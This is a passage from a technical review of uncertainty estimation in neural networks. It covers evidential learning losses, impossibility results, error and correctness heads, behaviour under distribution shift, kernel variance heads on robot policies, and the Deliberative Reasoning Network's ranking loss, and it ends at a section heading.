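A second-order predictor outputs a distribution D over values of q, so its developer must choose how to turn D into a loss. She can compute the loss for every q and average the results, weighted by D. This average is linear in D, which means that a half-and-half mixture of two distributions has a loss exactly halfway between theirs. An average can't be lower than the lowest value that goes into it, so no distribution beats a point mass, which puts all its weight on the single best q. For the coin, the averaged loss is

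0.21 + (mean of D − 0.7)² + variance of D

The loss thus penalises the very spread that the designers want to use as a measure of ignorance.

Alternatively, the developer can average q first and compute the loss of that average. This gives 0.21 + (mean of D − 0.7)², which doesn't depend on the variance of D, so every distribution with a mean of 0.7 reaches the minimum loss of 0.21.

| Predicted distribution D | Mean | Variance | Averaged loss | Loss of the averaged prediction |
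|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Half on 0.6, half on 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.010 | 0.220 | 0.210 |
| Beta(7, 3) | 0.7 | 0.019 | 0.229 | 0.210 |
| All values from 0 to 1 equally likely | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.250 |

Neither result depends on sample size. Seven heads in ten tosses and 7,000 in 10,000 give the same averages, so the averaged loss is lowest for a point mass on 0.7 in both cases. After a single toss that lands heads, it is lowest for a point mass on 1.

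Both effects appear in practice. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to output the parameters a and b of a Beta distribution, 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the random starting weights. With the averaged loss, a and b were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data, so the distributions were still narrowing. With the loss of the averaged prediction, a and b differed widely from run to run, so the spread of the distributions reflects the starting weights and the optimiser rather than the data.

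Evidential networks for numerical outcomes have a similar problem. They typically output four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a distribution over bell curves. The epistemic variance is β/((α − 1)ν) and the expected noise is β/(α − 1). Without a penalty term, the usual loss depends on β and ν only through β(1 + 1/ν). For example, when α = 2, setting β = 1 and ν = 1 gives an epistemic variance of 1 and an expected noise of 1, while setting β = 1.6 and ν = 4 gives 0.4 and 1.6. Both settings give the same loss whatever the outcome, so the data can determine the total of 2 but not how it divides between epistemic variance and noise.

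### Penalising certainty

Most evidential methods add a penalty for narrow distributions. The penalty measures how far D is from a flat distribution, in which every q is equally likely, and a weight λ sets its strength. This prevents the collapse to a point mass, but the developer's choice of λ largely determines the spread.

The coin shows how. Use the log loss, which is −log q on heads and −log(1 − q) on tails, and apply the penalty to each example. The best D then has a density proportional to exp(−average loss/λ), which is

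q^(0.7/λ) × (1 − q)^(0.3/λ)

With λ = 0.1 this is Beta(8, 4), the posterior a Bayesian would reach from a flat prior after seeing seven heads in ten tosses. Its standard deviation is 0.13. After 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the Bayesian's standard deviation would be 0.005, but the network's best output would still be Beta(8, 4). The best output always has the spread of a posterior based on 1/λ tosses, however many tosses the network was trained on.

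Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove this for a wide class of methods. They show that several losses with different motivations are equivalent, and that training on them fits the network to a target that doesn't depend on sample size. The result describes an ideal network with unlimited data, so a real network can behave differently.

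With λ = 0.1, the formula gives the best output a variance of 0.019 when the true probability is 0.5, and 0.011 when it is 0.1 or 0.9. So on inputs that the network has learned well, its "epistemic" variance depends only on the probability of the outcome, much as p(1 − p) does. A variance head trained this way on labels of right and wrong would therefore share the weakness of p(1 − p) as a guide to correctness.

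Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as an uncertainty budget because, for a given λ, the total uncertainty over the training examples is fixed and the network can only distribute it among them. They compare the evidential networks' distributions with a reference distribution, which they get by drawing many training sets, fitting an ordinary model to each and recording how much the predictions vary between models. In their simulation, the networks' distributions stayed far from this reference at every λ they tried between 0 and 0.5. Their theorem proves only that, for any source of data, some λ gives the wrong distribution at some input.

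### What the impossibility results prove

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) sets two minimum requirements for a second-order loss. First, as the sample grows, the uncertainty in the best output should on average never rise and should at some point fall. Second, with unlimited data, the best output should converge to a point mass on the true probability.

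They prove three results for repeated observations of one random outcome, such as coin tosses:

- The averaged loss fails the first requirement if the underlying loss is convex, as the squared error and the log loss are. The best output is a point mass at every sample size, so there is no uncertainty left to fall.
- With a penalty for certainty, a λ that is too small leads to the same failure.
- A λ that is too large violates the second requirement, because the best output stays spread out even with unlimited data.

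The proofs don't rule out a range of λ in between, though Bengs and colleagues expect that tighter bounds would narrow it. They also consider letting λ shrink as the sample grows, but object that the developer would then be controlling the uncertainty from outside. Shrinking λ works for the coin, where λ = 1/N after N tosses gives exactly the Bayesian's answer. In practice, though, a network needs a different N for every input, and λ is a single number. A familiar type of puzzle might have thousands of relevant training examples and City A almost none. Some evidential methods therefore estimate how densely the training data cover the area around an input and scale the evidence accordingly, so they depend on the accuracy of that estimate.

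In their simulation, unlike in the theorems, the spread shrinks with more data. For a fair coin and λ = 1, the entropy of the best distribution fell from 9.6 bits after ten tosses to 3.2 after 100,000. A flat distribution has an entropy of 9.97 bits, and a point mass has 0. For λ of 0.5 or more, the published values fit a variance of about λ/(2N), except in the smallest samples. The squared error gives this variance if the penalty counts once for the whole dataset, but in the paper's formula it counts once per example. λ still set the level of uncertainty in the simulation. After 100,000 tosses, the entropy was also 3.2 bits for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time, although the variance of the share of heads between samples is about five times smaller for that coin than for a fair one.

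The 2022 results concern particular losses, so a better one might exist. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) look for one by extending the idea of a proper scoring rule to whole distributions of belief. A loss for ordinary probabilities is proper if reporting one's true probability gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. They conclude that there seems to be no strictly proper loss for distributions of belief.

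A short calculation shows why. Suppose that a forecaster has some belief about a coin, in the form of a distribution over its probability of heads. She reports a distribution D and pays L(D, heads) or L(D, tails), depending on one toss. Given her belief, the probability of heads is the mean of her distribution, so she expects to pay

mean × L(D, heads) + (1 − mean) × L(D, tails)

The expected loss depends on the forecaster's belief only through its mean. For any given report, a forecaster who is sure that the probability is 0.7 expects the same loss as one who thinks it is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1. No loss can therefore make an honest report the uniquely best one for both. Some losses are proper but not strictly proper. For example, under the squared error of the averaged prediction, an honest report is as good as any other with the same mean.

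The theorems cover two broad groups of losses. One contains continuous losses that are lower exactly when D gives the observed outcome a higher average probability. The other contains losses that sometimes favour a D with a lower average probability for the observed outcome, as strong penalties for certainty do, provided that the loss doesn't penalise different mistakes too unequally. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't completely rule out other losses. The calculation above rules out strictly proper losses that compare any possible report with a single outcome, but it doesn't apply to losses that use more information. For example, the first forecaster gives two heads in two tosses of the same coin a probability of 0.49, and the second gives 0.58, so a loss that uses pairs of tosses could tell the forecasters apart.

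### Whether such heads can still rank inputs

Defenders of evidential networks can reply that many uses need only a ranking. A variance of 0.02 may mean nothing on its own, but the network can still give higher variances to inputs on which it is less reliable. Jürgens and colleagues accept that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only relative scores, and think this probably explains why evidential methods do well at it. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from users' clicks, takes this view in practice. It accepts the theoretical criticism and treats evidential learning as a heuristic, using a penalty for certainty and early stopping to keep the distributions from collapsing.

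Shen and colleagues argue that evidential networks can detect unfamiliar inputs despite quantifying uncertainty poorly. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the networks rank answers well by correctness, because, as the first section explained, an unfamiliar problem can be easy and a familiar-looking one misleading. On familiar problems, an ideal evidential network ranks answers much as p(1 − p) would, which the developer could compute from an ordinary probability. Any further benefit must come from a real network's departures from this ideal. One such departure comes from early stopping, which makes the score depend on when the developer ended training.

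The case for heads that learn from an ensemble is stronger, because their spread has a definite target. In distillation, the developer trains an ensemble and then trains one network to reproduce the distribution of its members' predictions, so the training data include probabilities as well as outcomes. Suppose five members estimate the probability that a coin lands heads as 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. Their variance is 0.005, and a Beta distribution with the same mean and variance is roughly Beta(29, 12). Bengs and colleagues say that a meaningful second-order loss would need a sample of probabilities, but that none exists in nature because the true probability at an input is a constant. The ensemble members' estimates serve as a substitute for that sample.

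Shen and colleagues propose a version that trains each model on a different random resample of the data, and report that a distilled network outperforms existing evidential methods on tasks that use uncertainty. A distilled head's output can fairly be called epistemic in the ensemble sense, but like the ensemble's, it doesn't reveal mistakes that all the members share.

### Heads that predict the model's own error

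A more direct approach is to train a head to predict the size of the model's recorded errors. If the head predicts the squared error (y − μ)² and is trained with a squared-error loss, its best output at each input is the average of (y − μ)². This is the same quantity that a Gaussian variance head estimates when its mean stays fixed. In the example with noise 1 and an error of 2 in the mean, it is again 5.

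Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP), which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2021, is meant to remove the noise. As Bengs and colleagues summarise it, epistemic uncertainty in DEUP is the expected loss of the actual model minus that of the best possible model. In the example, this is 5 − 1 = 4, the squared error of the mean. This difference measures how far the model is from the truth, which disagreement within an ensemble can miss.

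The subtraction requires a separate estimate of the noise because the average squared error combines noise with error in the mean. An average squared error of 5 could come from a noise variance of 1 and a mean that is off by 2, or from a noise variance of 5 and a perfect mean. Using the Gaussian head's variance as the noise estimate doesn't distinguish these cases, since that variance may itself be 5, which would make the difference zero. The noise can instead be estimated from repeated outcomes at the same input, because half the average squared difference between two such outcomes equals the noise variance, whatever the model predicts.

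Reasoning problems with a definite solution, such as the City A puzzle, have no noise to subtract, so the predicted error is already epistemic uncertainty in DEUP's sense. Training a head to predict whether the answer is wrong then amounts to training a correctness head.

A model that outputs probabilities also provides a prediction of its own loss. If it gives an answer a probability q of being correct and the true probability is p, it implies an expected squared error of q(1 − q). The actual expected error differs from this by

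(p − q)(1 − 2q)

For example, if q is 0.7 and p is 0.4, the model's implied loss is 0.21 but the actual loss is 0.33. An error head can improve on the implied loss only where the model is miscalibrated, meaning that q differs from p. If the model is calibrated within every group of inputs that the head can distinguish, the head cannot improve on the implied loss. The head also cannot detect miscalibration at q = 0.5, because the squared error there is 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong. When an error head does help, the developer could use the same information to correct the model's probabilities.

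The choice of training errors matters even more than the formula. Errors on the model's own training examples are too small, for the same reason that a Gaussian head's variance can be too small. Held-out examples from the same source fix this, but only for familiar inputs. If a model gets 5% of familiar puzzles wrong and 40% of unfamiliar ones, a head trained only on familiar puzzles has no examples from which to learn the 40%. A developer could train the model on four types of puzzle, record its errors on a fifth, and repeat until each type has been left out once. The head could then be trained on labelled errors from types that were new to the model. The training loss still cannot guarantee that the head will assign a similar risk to a sixth type, because that depends on what the sixth type has in common with the others.

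### Correctness labels and proper scoring rules

A correctness head outputs a probability q that an answer is right. Squared error and log loss are both strictly proper, so the expected loss is lowest when q equals the true share of correct answers among those that give the head the same input. The impossibility results don't apply, because the head outputs the probability that an answer is right and the labels record whether each answer was right.

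These losses reward both calibration and discrimination. Suppose that a head outputs 0.9 for a group of answers of which 70% are correct. Its average squared error is 0.21 + (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.25. Changing the output to 0.7 lowers the error to 0.21. If the head can also separate the group into one half that is 90% correct and another that is 50% correct, outputting 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second lowers the error to 0.17. A head with too little data or flexibility may miss both improvements, even though each would lower its loss.

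A Gaussian variance head can learn the same quantity or a much less useful one, depending on whether its mean is fixed or learned. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and let p again be the true probability of a correct answer. If the network learns the mean as well, the mean becomes p and the best variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for an answer with a 10% chance of being right. If the developer fixes the mean at 1, the best variance is the average of (Y − 1)², which is 1 − p, or 0.9 for the same answer. With the mean fixed this way, low variance does indicate a high probability of being correct, but only because the head has become a correctness head. A ranking loss, such as Xu and colleagues use, compares the variances of candidate answers, so it doesn't by itself turn them into probabilities.

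All of this holds only for the training distribution, because the average loss contains no term for problems outside the training data. Suppose that answers with fluent, confident reasoning are correct 95% of the time on the training problems, and that the head detects only fluency. Its best output for those answers is 0.95. If a new kind of misleading puzzle produces equally fluent reasoning that is right only 70% of the time, the head will still output 0.95.

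The table lists the ideal output for each loss, assuming enough data and a sufficiently flexible head.

| Training loss | Quantity that the head estimates | Is it epistemic? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian negative log-likelihood | Noise plus the squared error of the mean | Only in part, and the head can't separate the parts |
| Loss averaged over the predicted distribution | The probability of each outcome, with zero spread | No |
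| Loss of the averaged prediction | The averaged prediction, with the spread left undetermined | No |
| Averaged loss with a penalty for certainty | A spread that depends on λ and the probability of each outcome | No, though it may help to detect unfamiliar inputs |
| Distillation from an ensemble | Disagreement among the ensemble's members | Yes, in the ensemble sense |
| Prediction of the model's own error | Expected error, including noise | Only after subtracting a separate estimate of the noise |
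| Proper scoring rule on correctness labels | Probability that the answer is correct, on the training distribution | Not separately, but it is the probability a user needs |

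## Variance estimates under distribution shift: theory and tests outside language reasoning

A training loss determines a head's ideal output only for inputs like those in the training data. For other inputs, the output depends on the network's architecture, the optimiser and the random starting weights. Researchers have tested variance estimates on such inputs mostly with images and simulated robots, where they can control how far a test input differs from the training data.

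### Why the training loss leaves new inputs undecided

Suppose the long puzzles in a training set are exactly the ones with many negations, and the language model often gets them wrong. One variance head could output a high variance for long puzzles, and another for puzzles with many negations. The two heads give the same output on every training puzzle, so they have the same loss under any loss function. Their outputs also match on held-out puzzles from the same source. On a short puzzle with many negations, the first head outputs a low variance and the second a high one. If negations cause the model's errors, only the second head is useful there, but the developer has no data showing which one she has trained.

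This problem is called underspecification. Developers usually select a model for its low average loss on the training distribution and then check it on a random held-out sample, as *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes. Neither step distinguishes between models that differ only on other inputs. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) exposes such differences by training several models that perform similarly on familiar data but behave differently out of distribution. It concludes that all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent.

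Networks don't extrapolate at random, so a variance head may well learn a rule that also holds outside the training distribution. The argument shows only that a low training loss is not evidence that the head has learned such a rule.

The map from variance to probability can fail too. A developer fits it to the share of correct answers at each variance on familiar problems, so it stays valid in a new domain only if that share stays the same. Suppose the head assigns a variance of 0.02 to both ordinary puzzles, of which the model gets 98% right, and trap puzzles, of which it gets 40% right. If 5% of the puzzles with this variance are traps, 95% of the answers are correct (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40). If half are traps, only 69% are correct, even though the head and the model's accuracy on each type of puzzle haven't changed.

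Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each outcome for a given input stays the same. For a frozen language model and puzzles with definite solutions, every shift is a covariate shift, because the model's chance of solving a given puzzle doesn't depend on where the puzzle came from. Calibration therefore holds under such shifts if all puzzles assigned the same variance have the same chance of a correct answer, since their mix then makes no difference. Ordinary calibration is a much weaker property, which requires only that their average chance be right for one mix.

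### Feature collapse

A variance head usually takes a network's features (its hidden states) as input, not the original input itself. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) writes such a network as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h extracts the features and g is the output layer. If h gives two inputs the same features, any head on those features will give them the same variance, no matter how much the head is trained.

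Feature collapse occurs when h maps an unfamiliar input to the features of a familiar one. Ordinary training allows this because a network can discard any information that doesn't help it predict the training labels. For example, a network that learns to tell cats from dogs by their ears may give a fox the features of a dog. A head that has learned to output low variance for dogs will then output low variance for the fox too.

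*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) prevents this by constraining how h changes distances:

a × d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b × d(x, x′)

Here d is a distance between inputs, and a and b are positive constants. The lower bound keeps the features of different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. To get both bounds, the paper combines residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, with spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer's weights can stretch a vector. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, the result was close to ideal.

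The guarantee weakens with depth. If the term a residual layer adds differs between any two inputs by at most half the distance between them, the layer preserves at least half of that distance. Ten such layers are guaranteed to preserve only 0.5¹⁰ of it, about a thousandth. Two different inputs therefore can't end up with identical representations, but unfamiliar inputs can still end up very close to familiar ones.

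*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) objects that spectral normalisation also restricts the choice of network, because it needs residual layers, and proposes comparing inputs with learned prototypes instead. Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, have residual layers, and *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) includes them among the networks its method suits. But spectral normalisation acts throughout training, so a developer who adds a variance head to a finished language model would have to retrain the model to benefit.

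### A variance computed from distance

If the features keep unfamiliar inputs apart from the training data, a head can compute its variance from an input's distance to that data instead of learning it. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) replaces a network's output layer with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. The variance of the Gaussian process grows with that distance.

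Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, use the same kind of variance without changing the network at all. They measure the similarity of two feature vectors z and z′ with a Gaussian kernel:

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The variance of a new input is then

u(z) = 1 − k(z)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(z)

Here k(z) lists the similarities between the new input and each training input, K contains the similarities among the training inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The bandwidth ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and λ is a small constant. With a single training input, the formula reduces to 1 − k²/(1 + λ). For λ = 0.01 it gives these values:

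| Distance from the training input | Similarity | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 0.1ℓ | 0.995 | 0.020 |
| ℓ | 0.607 | 0.636 |
| 2ℓ | 0.135 | 0.982 |

The formula contains no labels, so it measures how novel a puzzle is. If the developer changed every training label from "correct" to "incorrect" but kept the features, the variances would stay the same. A puzzle very close to a training puzzle gets a variance of 0.02 even if the model answered that training puzzle wrongly.

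Keller and colleagues mention a mathematical link between novelty and error. With λ = 0, the square root of u is the largest error that interpolation between the training points can make, over all target functions up to a fixed level of roughness. Low variance therefore limits the error if the correct output changes smoothly with the features and the predictor interpolates correct values. A language model needn't meet either condition. It may have learned wrong answers to its training puzzles, and changing "west" to "east" in a puzzle can reverse the solution while barely changing the features.

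### Calibration on distorted images and unfamiliar text

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on images with 16 types of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five levels of intensity. For each of the 80 combinations they computed the ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The table gives the median ECE and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the distorted test sets exceeded.

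| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Ordinary network, recalibrated on clean images | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout throughout the network | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Bayesian last layer | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
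| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Recalibration on clean images worked well for clean or mildly distorted images, but its error rose steeply as the distortions grew stronger. On a dataset of advertising clicks, where Ovadia and colleagues created shift by replacing some of the input categories at random, recalibration worsened the median Brier score from 0.385 to 0.391.

Ensembles performed best overall, and five members gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters didn't match them, so the advantage doesn't come from size alone. But every method, including ensembles, got worse as shift increased.

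The two last-layer methods resemble variance heads most closely, because they estimate uncertainty only in the final layer and take the features as given. On CIFAR-10 they were about as badly calibrated as an ordinary network. Another experiment trained text classifiers on ten newsgroup topics and tested them on other topics and on unrelated text. The last-layer methods made more high-confidence errors there than an ordinary network did. Feature collapse would produce this result, although the study didn't examine the features. A Gaussian process as the last layer did no better on CIFAR-10, but it lacked the constraint that the 2020 method described above added to keep the features apart.

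Even with the best method, high-confidence predictions were often wrong. In a test on DNA sequences from ten familiar and 60 unfamiliar classes of bacteria, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a stated probability of at least 0.9 were correct. The classifiers could name only the ten familiar classes, so they were bound to be wrong about the rest, but a good uncertainty estimate would have put those predictions below 0.9.

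### Evidential networks away from their training data

Evidential networks output a distribution over probabilities, which gives them a separate output for epistemic uncertainty. In a simulation by Jürgens and colleagues, the spread of these distributions differed from that of a reference distribution, which shows how much ordinary networks vary between training sets. The simulation had one input, x, between 0 and 1, and the probability of a positive outcome was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). All the training data came from the lower half of the range, and the difference was especially large in the upper half. A second simulation with numerical outcomes supported the same conclusion.

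The set-up also shows why even a perfect match with the reference distribution would not be enough. The probability of a positive outcome is always at least 0.5 in the lower half but falls as low as 0.1 in the upper half. Networks that extend the training pattern to the upper half will predict "positive" there and usually be wrong. If networks from different training sets all do this, the reference distribution will be narrow where the predictions are bad.

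Shen and colleagues tested evidential networks on real images. As they enlarged the training set, test accuracy rose but epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant, as their theory predicts. They also varied λ, the weight of the penalty for certainty, from 0.1 to 0.0001. Smaller values always made the networks better at detecting images from other datasets. With λ = 0.0001, the ideal network assigns every familiar image about 10,000 observations' worth of evidence, however many images it has trained on. The best setting for detecting unfamiliar images therefore makes the amount of evidence arbitrary.

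*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and found the high correlations between aleatoric and epistemic estimates mentioned in the first section. De Jong and colleagues object that valid estimates may correlate too, but this explains only part of the correlations. On ImageNet, this unavoidable correlation is at most 0.45 by the benchmark's estimate, while the rank correlation was at least 0.78 for all 12 methods that produce both estimates.

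Their test of novelty detection mixed clean images with mildly distorted ones, on which accuracy fell by 27%. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty did worst of the 18 methods they could run on ImageNet, with an AUROC of 0.675. It uses spectral normalisation, the standard remedy for feature collapse, and then measures how densely the training data cover an image's features. Mild distortions may be an unusually hard test for it. Keller and colleagues cite several comparisons in which distance-based methods detected unfamiliar inputs at least as well as ensembles.

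The Mahalanobis method, which also measures distance from the training features, ranked first at detecting distorted images. However, it was the only method that Mucsányi and colleagues had trained specifically to detect distortions of this strength, and its advantage disappeared on slightly stronger ones. Although it could detect these distortions, it was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones on clean images.

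On clean images, most methods ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as an ordinary network's own probability did, with AUROCs within 0.014 of its AUROC. Two evidential methods did considerably better, but they classified fewer images correctly. Their advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues set aside the least certain images and measured accuracy on the rest.

The 2026 benchmark in *probly* is less favourable to evidential networks. On ImageNet, the same two methods, EDL and PostNet, were consistently worse than an ordinary network at deciding which images to decline to classify. They were also among the worst at detecting images from quite different datasets, a task on which deep ensembles clearly beat the ordinary network. This weakens the claim that evidential networks are at least good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, a claim that rested largely on smaller, easier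 datasets such as CIFAR-10.

### Kernel-variance heads on robot policies

The October 2026 study by Keller and colleagues is the most detailed test so far of distance-based variance. The researchers used SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action policy, on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks. A vision-language-action policy is a neural network that controls a robot using camera images, a written instruction and the robot's own position. They first trained SmolVLA on 1,437 demonstrations, which covered three of the ten tasks and 30 other tasks.

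They then fitted two heads with the kernel formula above. The context head uses features from the part of the policy that processes images and instructions, and the decoder head uses features from the part that generates movements. Each head compares the robot's starting situation with those in the training demonstrations. Fitting a head requires neither gradient training nor a record of whether the robot succeeded.

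The main competitors were scores that measure how much two separately trained policies disagree. The best known is velocity-field disagreement, which compares the movements that the two policies generate. The researchers repeated the whole study with three random seeds. For each score, they tested whether tasks with higher average uncertainty had lower success rates. They also measured how much success improved when a stronger policy took over the most uncertain situations, on a scale where 0 is choosing the situations at random and 1 is the best choice with hindsight.

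| Score | Policies needed | Rank correlation with task failure | Handover gain, all situations | Handover gain, within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context head | 1 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Decoder head | 1 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Velocity-field disagreement | 2 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| GU, another ensemble score | 2 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | – | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0 |

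Both heads matched the ensembles with far less compute. On a graphics processor, the context head scored 500 situations in 0.8 minutes, while velocity-field disagreement took 38.8 minutes, almost 50 times as long. The ensemble scores also require training a second policy and updating it whenever the first one changes.

The heads were also useful for choosing new training data. The researchers used each score to select 75 demonstrations over 15 rounds and retrained the policy after each round. The final success rate was 65.7% with the context head, 61.8% with the decoder head, 61.9% with velocity-field disagreement, 64.4% with GU and 54.7% with random selection. The heads were useful partly because adding a demonstration lowers the variance of its starting situation to the minimum, so they never selected the same one twice, while the ensemble scores sometimes did. With three seeds, the differences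 between the better methods may be due to chance.

The number of demonstrations the policy had trained on for a task (last row of the table) predicted success at least as well as any uncertainty score. At the start, the policy succeeded in 70–88% of attempts on the three tasks with demonstrations and almost never on the other seven. Any score that separates the tasks in the training data from the rest will therefore appear to predict success very well here. Even the spread of a single policy's actions, which isn't a measure of epistemic uncertainty, had a correlation of 0.43.

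Ranking situations within one task is harder, and the count of demonstrations can't do it because it gives every situation in a task the same score. Every score's handover gain within tasks was close to zero. Only the decoder head's gain had a confidence interval that excluded zero, and that head's AUROC for predicting failure within tasks was just 0.61. This doesn't prove that the scores are poor, because after ten rounds of random requests, 44% of the variance in success came from differences between repeated attempts at the same situation and only 20–25% from lasting differences between situations in a task. Even a ranking based on one observed attempt by each policy achieved a handover gain of only 0.27 on the other attempts.

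To get a clearer answer, the researchers varied the inputs within tasks. They trained new policies on demonstrations of all ten tasks, then reworded instructions, dimmed lights, moved cameras and blacked out images. The decoder head distinguished altered starting situations from normal ones with an average AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the context head and 0.80 for velocity-field disagreement. The gains from handing over situations within a task to a stronger policy rose to 0.46, 0.40 and 0.40, respectively. But the stronger policy had trained on the same kinds of alteration, so it was good at the very situations that the scores flagged.

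A head can miss a change that its input contains. In one test, the researchers shifted the robot's reported position by 3 cm. A head given only the robot's state detected the shift perfectly, while the context head did no better than chance. The context head compresses 2,888 values, eight of which describe the robot's state, to 512, and that compression may well have hidden the shift.

Alterations that were easier to detect tended to reduce success more, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79. But some that the decoder head detected almost perfectly reduced success by less than 20 percentage points, while others caused complete failure. Changes to the scene that it detected only moderately well reduced success by about 40 points. Keller and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity is not the same as harm. They acknowledge that they tested only one policy architecture in one simulator and didn't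 compare their heads with simpler distance measures.

### Applying these results to reasoning problems

The arguments about underspecification and feature collapse apply to any network, including one that takes puzzles as input. They explain how a variance head can fail, but not how often it will. The experiments don't provide that rate either, because error rates on blurred photographs are a poor guide to error rates on logic puzzles.

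The image and robot tests probably overstate how well novelty predicts correctness. Blur makes an image both unusual and harder to classify, so novelty and error rise together. The City A puzzle is misleading but doesn't look unusual. Its features in a language model may be close to those of many easy geography questions, in which case a kernel head would give it a low variance.

A kernel head that reads only the question gives every candidate answer the same variance, so it cannot help choose between them. A head that also reads each candidate could, but in the City A puzzle it might assign lower variance to the wrong answer, "west". That answer fits the familiar association with Chile and might be closer to the training data than the correct answer, "east".

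The robot study does offer a lesson in how to test variance heads. If a developer evaluates a head on a mixture of arithmetic, logic and geography problems, it may score well just by detecting which subjects the model was trained on. The developer can check this by ranking the problems by the number of training examples for each subject, as the robot study did with demonstrations, and by measuring discrimination within each subject. If the model samples its answers, the developer should also draw several per question, since a single answer may be right or wrong by chance.

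A novelty score may still be useful for reasoning problems even if it can't show that an answer is correct. In the robot experiments, handing unfamiliar situations to the second policy helped where that policy had learned to deal with them, but not where both policies failed. A developer could likewise pass unfamiliar puzzles to a stronger model, but would first need to know that it solves more of them.

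## Choosing the answer with the lowest variance: the Deliberative Reasoning Network

Xu and colleagues use the Deliberative Reasoning Network (DRN) to solve puzzles such as City A by choosing the answer with the lowest variance. They call this rule the principle of minimum uncertainty and propose it as a replacement for choosing the most probable answer. Unlike a kernel head, the DRN learns its variance from labels that mark the correct answer.

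### How the network reaches an answer

DRN treats each possible answer as a hypothesis C. Its belief about C, given the evidence E in the puzzle, is a Gaussian distribution over an abstract space of meanings:

p(z | C, E) = N(z | μ, σ²I)

Here z is a point in that space, μ is the centre of the belief and σ² is its variance. The identity matrix I makes the variance the same in every direction, so one number describes the distribution's width. Xu and colleagues intend the variance to be high when the evidence is sparse, ambiguous or contradictory.

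For the City A puzzle, DRN works as follows:

1. A small language model, DistilBERT or BERT, turns the text and the two hypotheses, "west" and "east", into vectors.
2. For each hypothesis, DRN uses its current belief to search the text for relevant evidence, then updates the belief with what it finds. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps (three in the example that Xu and colleagues plot).
3. A small network takes the final belief and the evidence for each hypothesis and outputs one variance.
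4. DRN returns the hypothesis with the lower variance.

A second version adds a variance head to the language model Mistral-7B, whose weights stay frozen. Mistral generates a rationale supporting each hypothesis, and the head assigns a variance to the puzzle and rationale together. The system chooses the hypothesis whose rationale has the lowest variance.

### The ranking loss

The core of the training is what Xu and colleagues call the uncertainty ranking loss:

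loss = σ²_true + Σ max(0, m − σ²_false)

The first term is the variance of the correct hypothesis. The sum runs over the wrong hypotheses, and m is a margin that the developer chooses. With m = 1, the City A puzzle could give these values:

| Variance of "east" (correct) | Variance of "west" (wrong) | Loss | DRN's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.42 | East |
| 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.60 + 0.98 = 1.58 | West |
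| 0.02 | 1.50 | 0.02 + 0 = 0.02 | East |

Training therefore pushes the variance of the correct answer towards zero and the variance of each wrong answer up to the margin, beyond which a higher variance does not reduce the loss further. The full DRN adds two more terms to the loss, one that pushes the centres of competing beliefs apart and one that guides the search for evidence. The Mistral head trains on the ranking loss alone.

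### Does the variance measure epistemic uncertainty?

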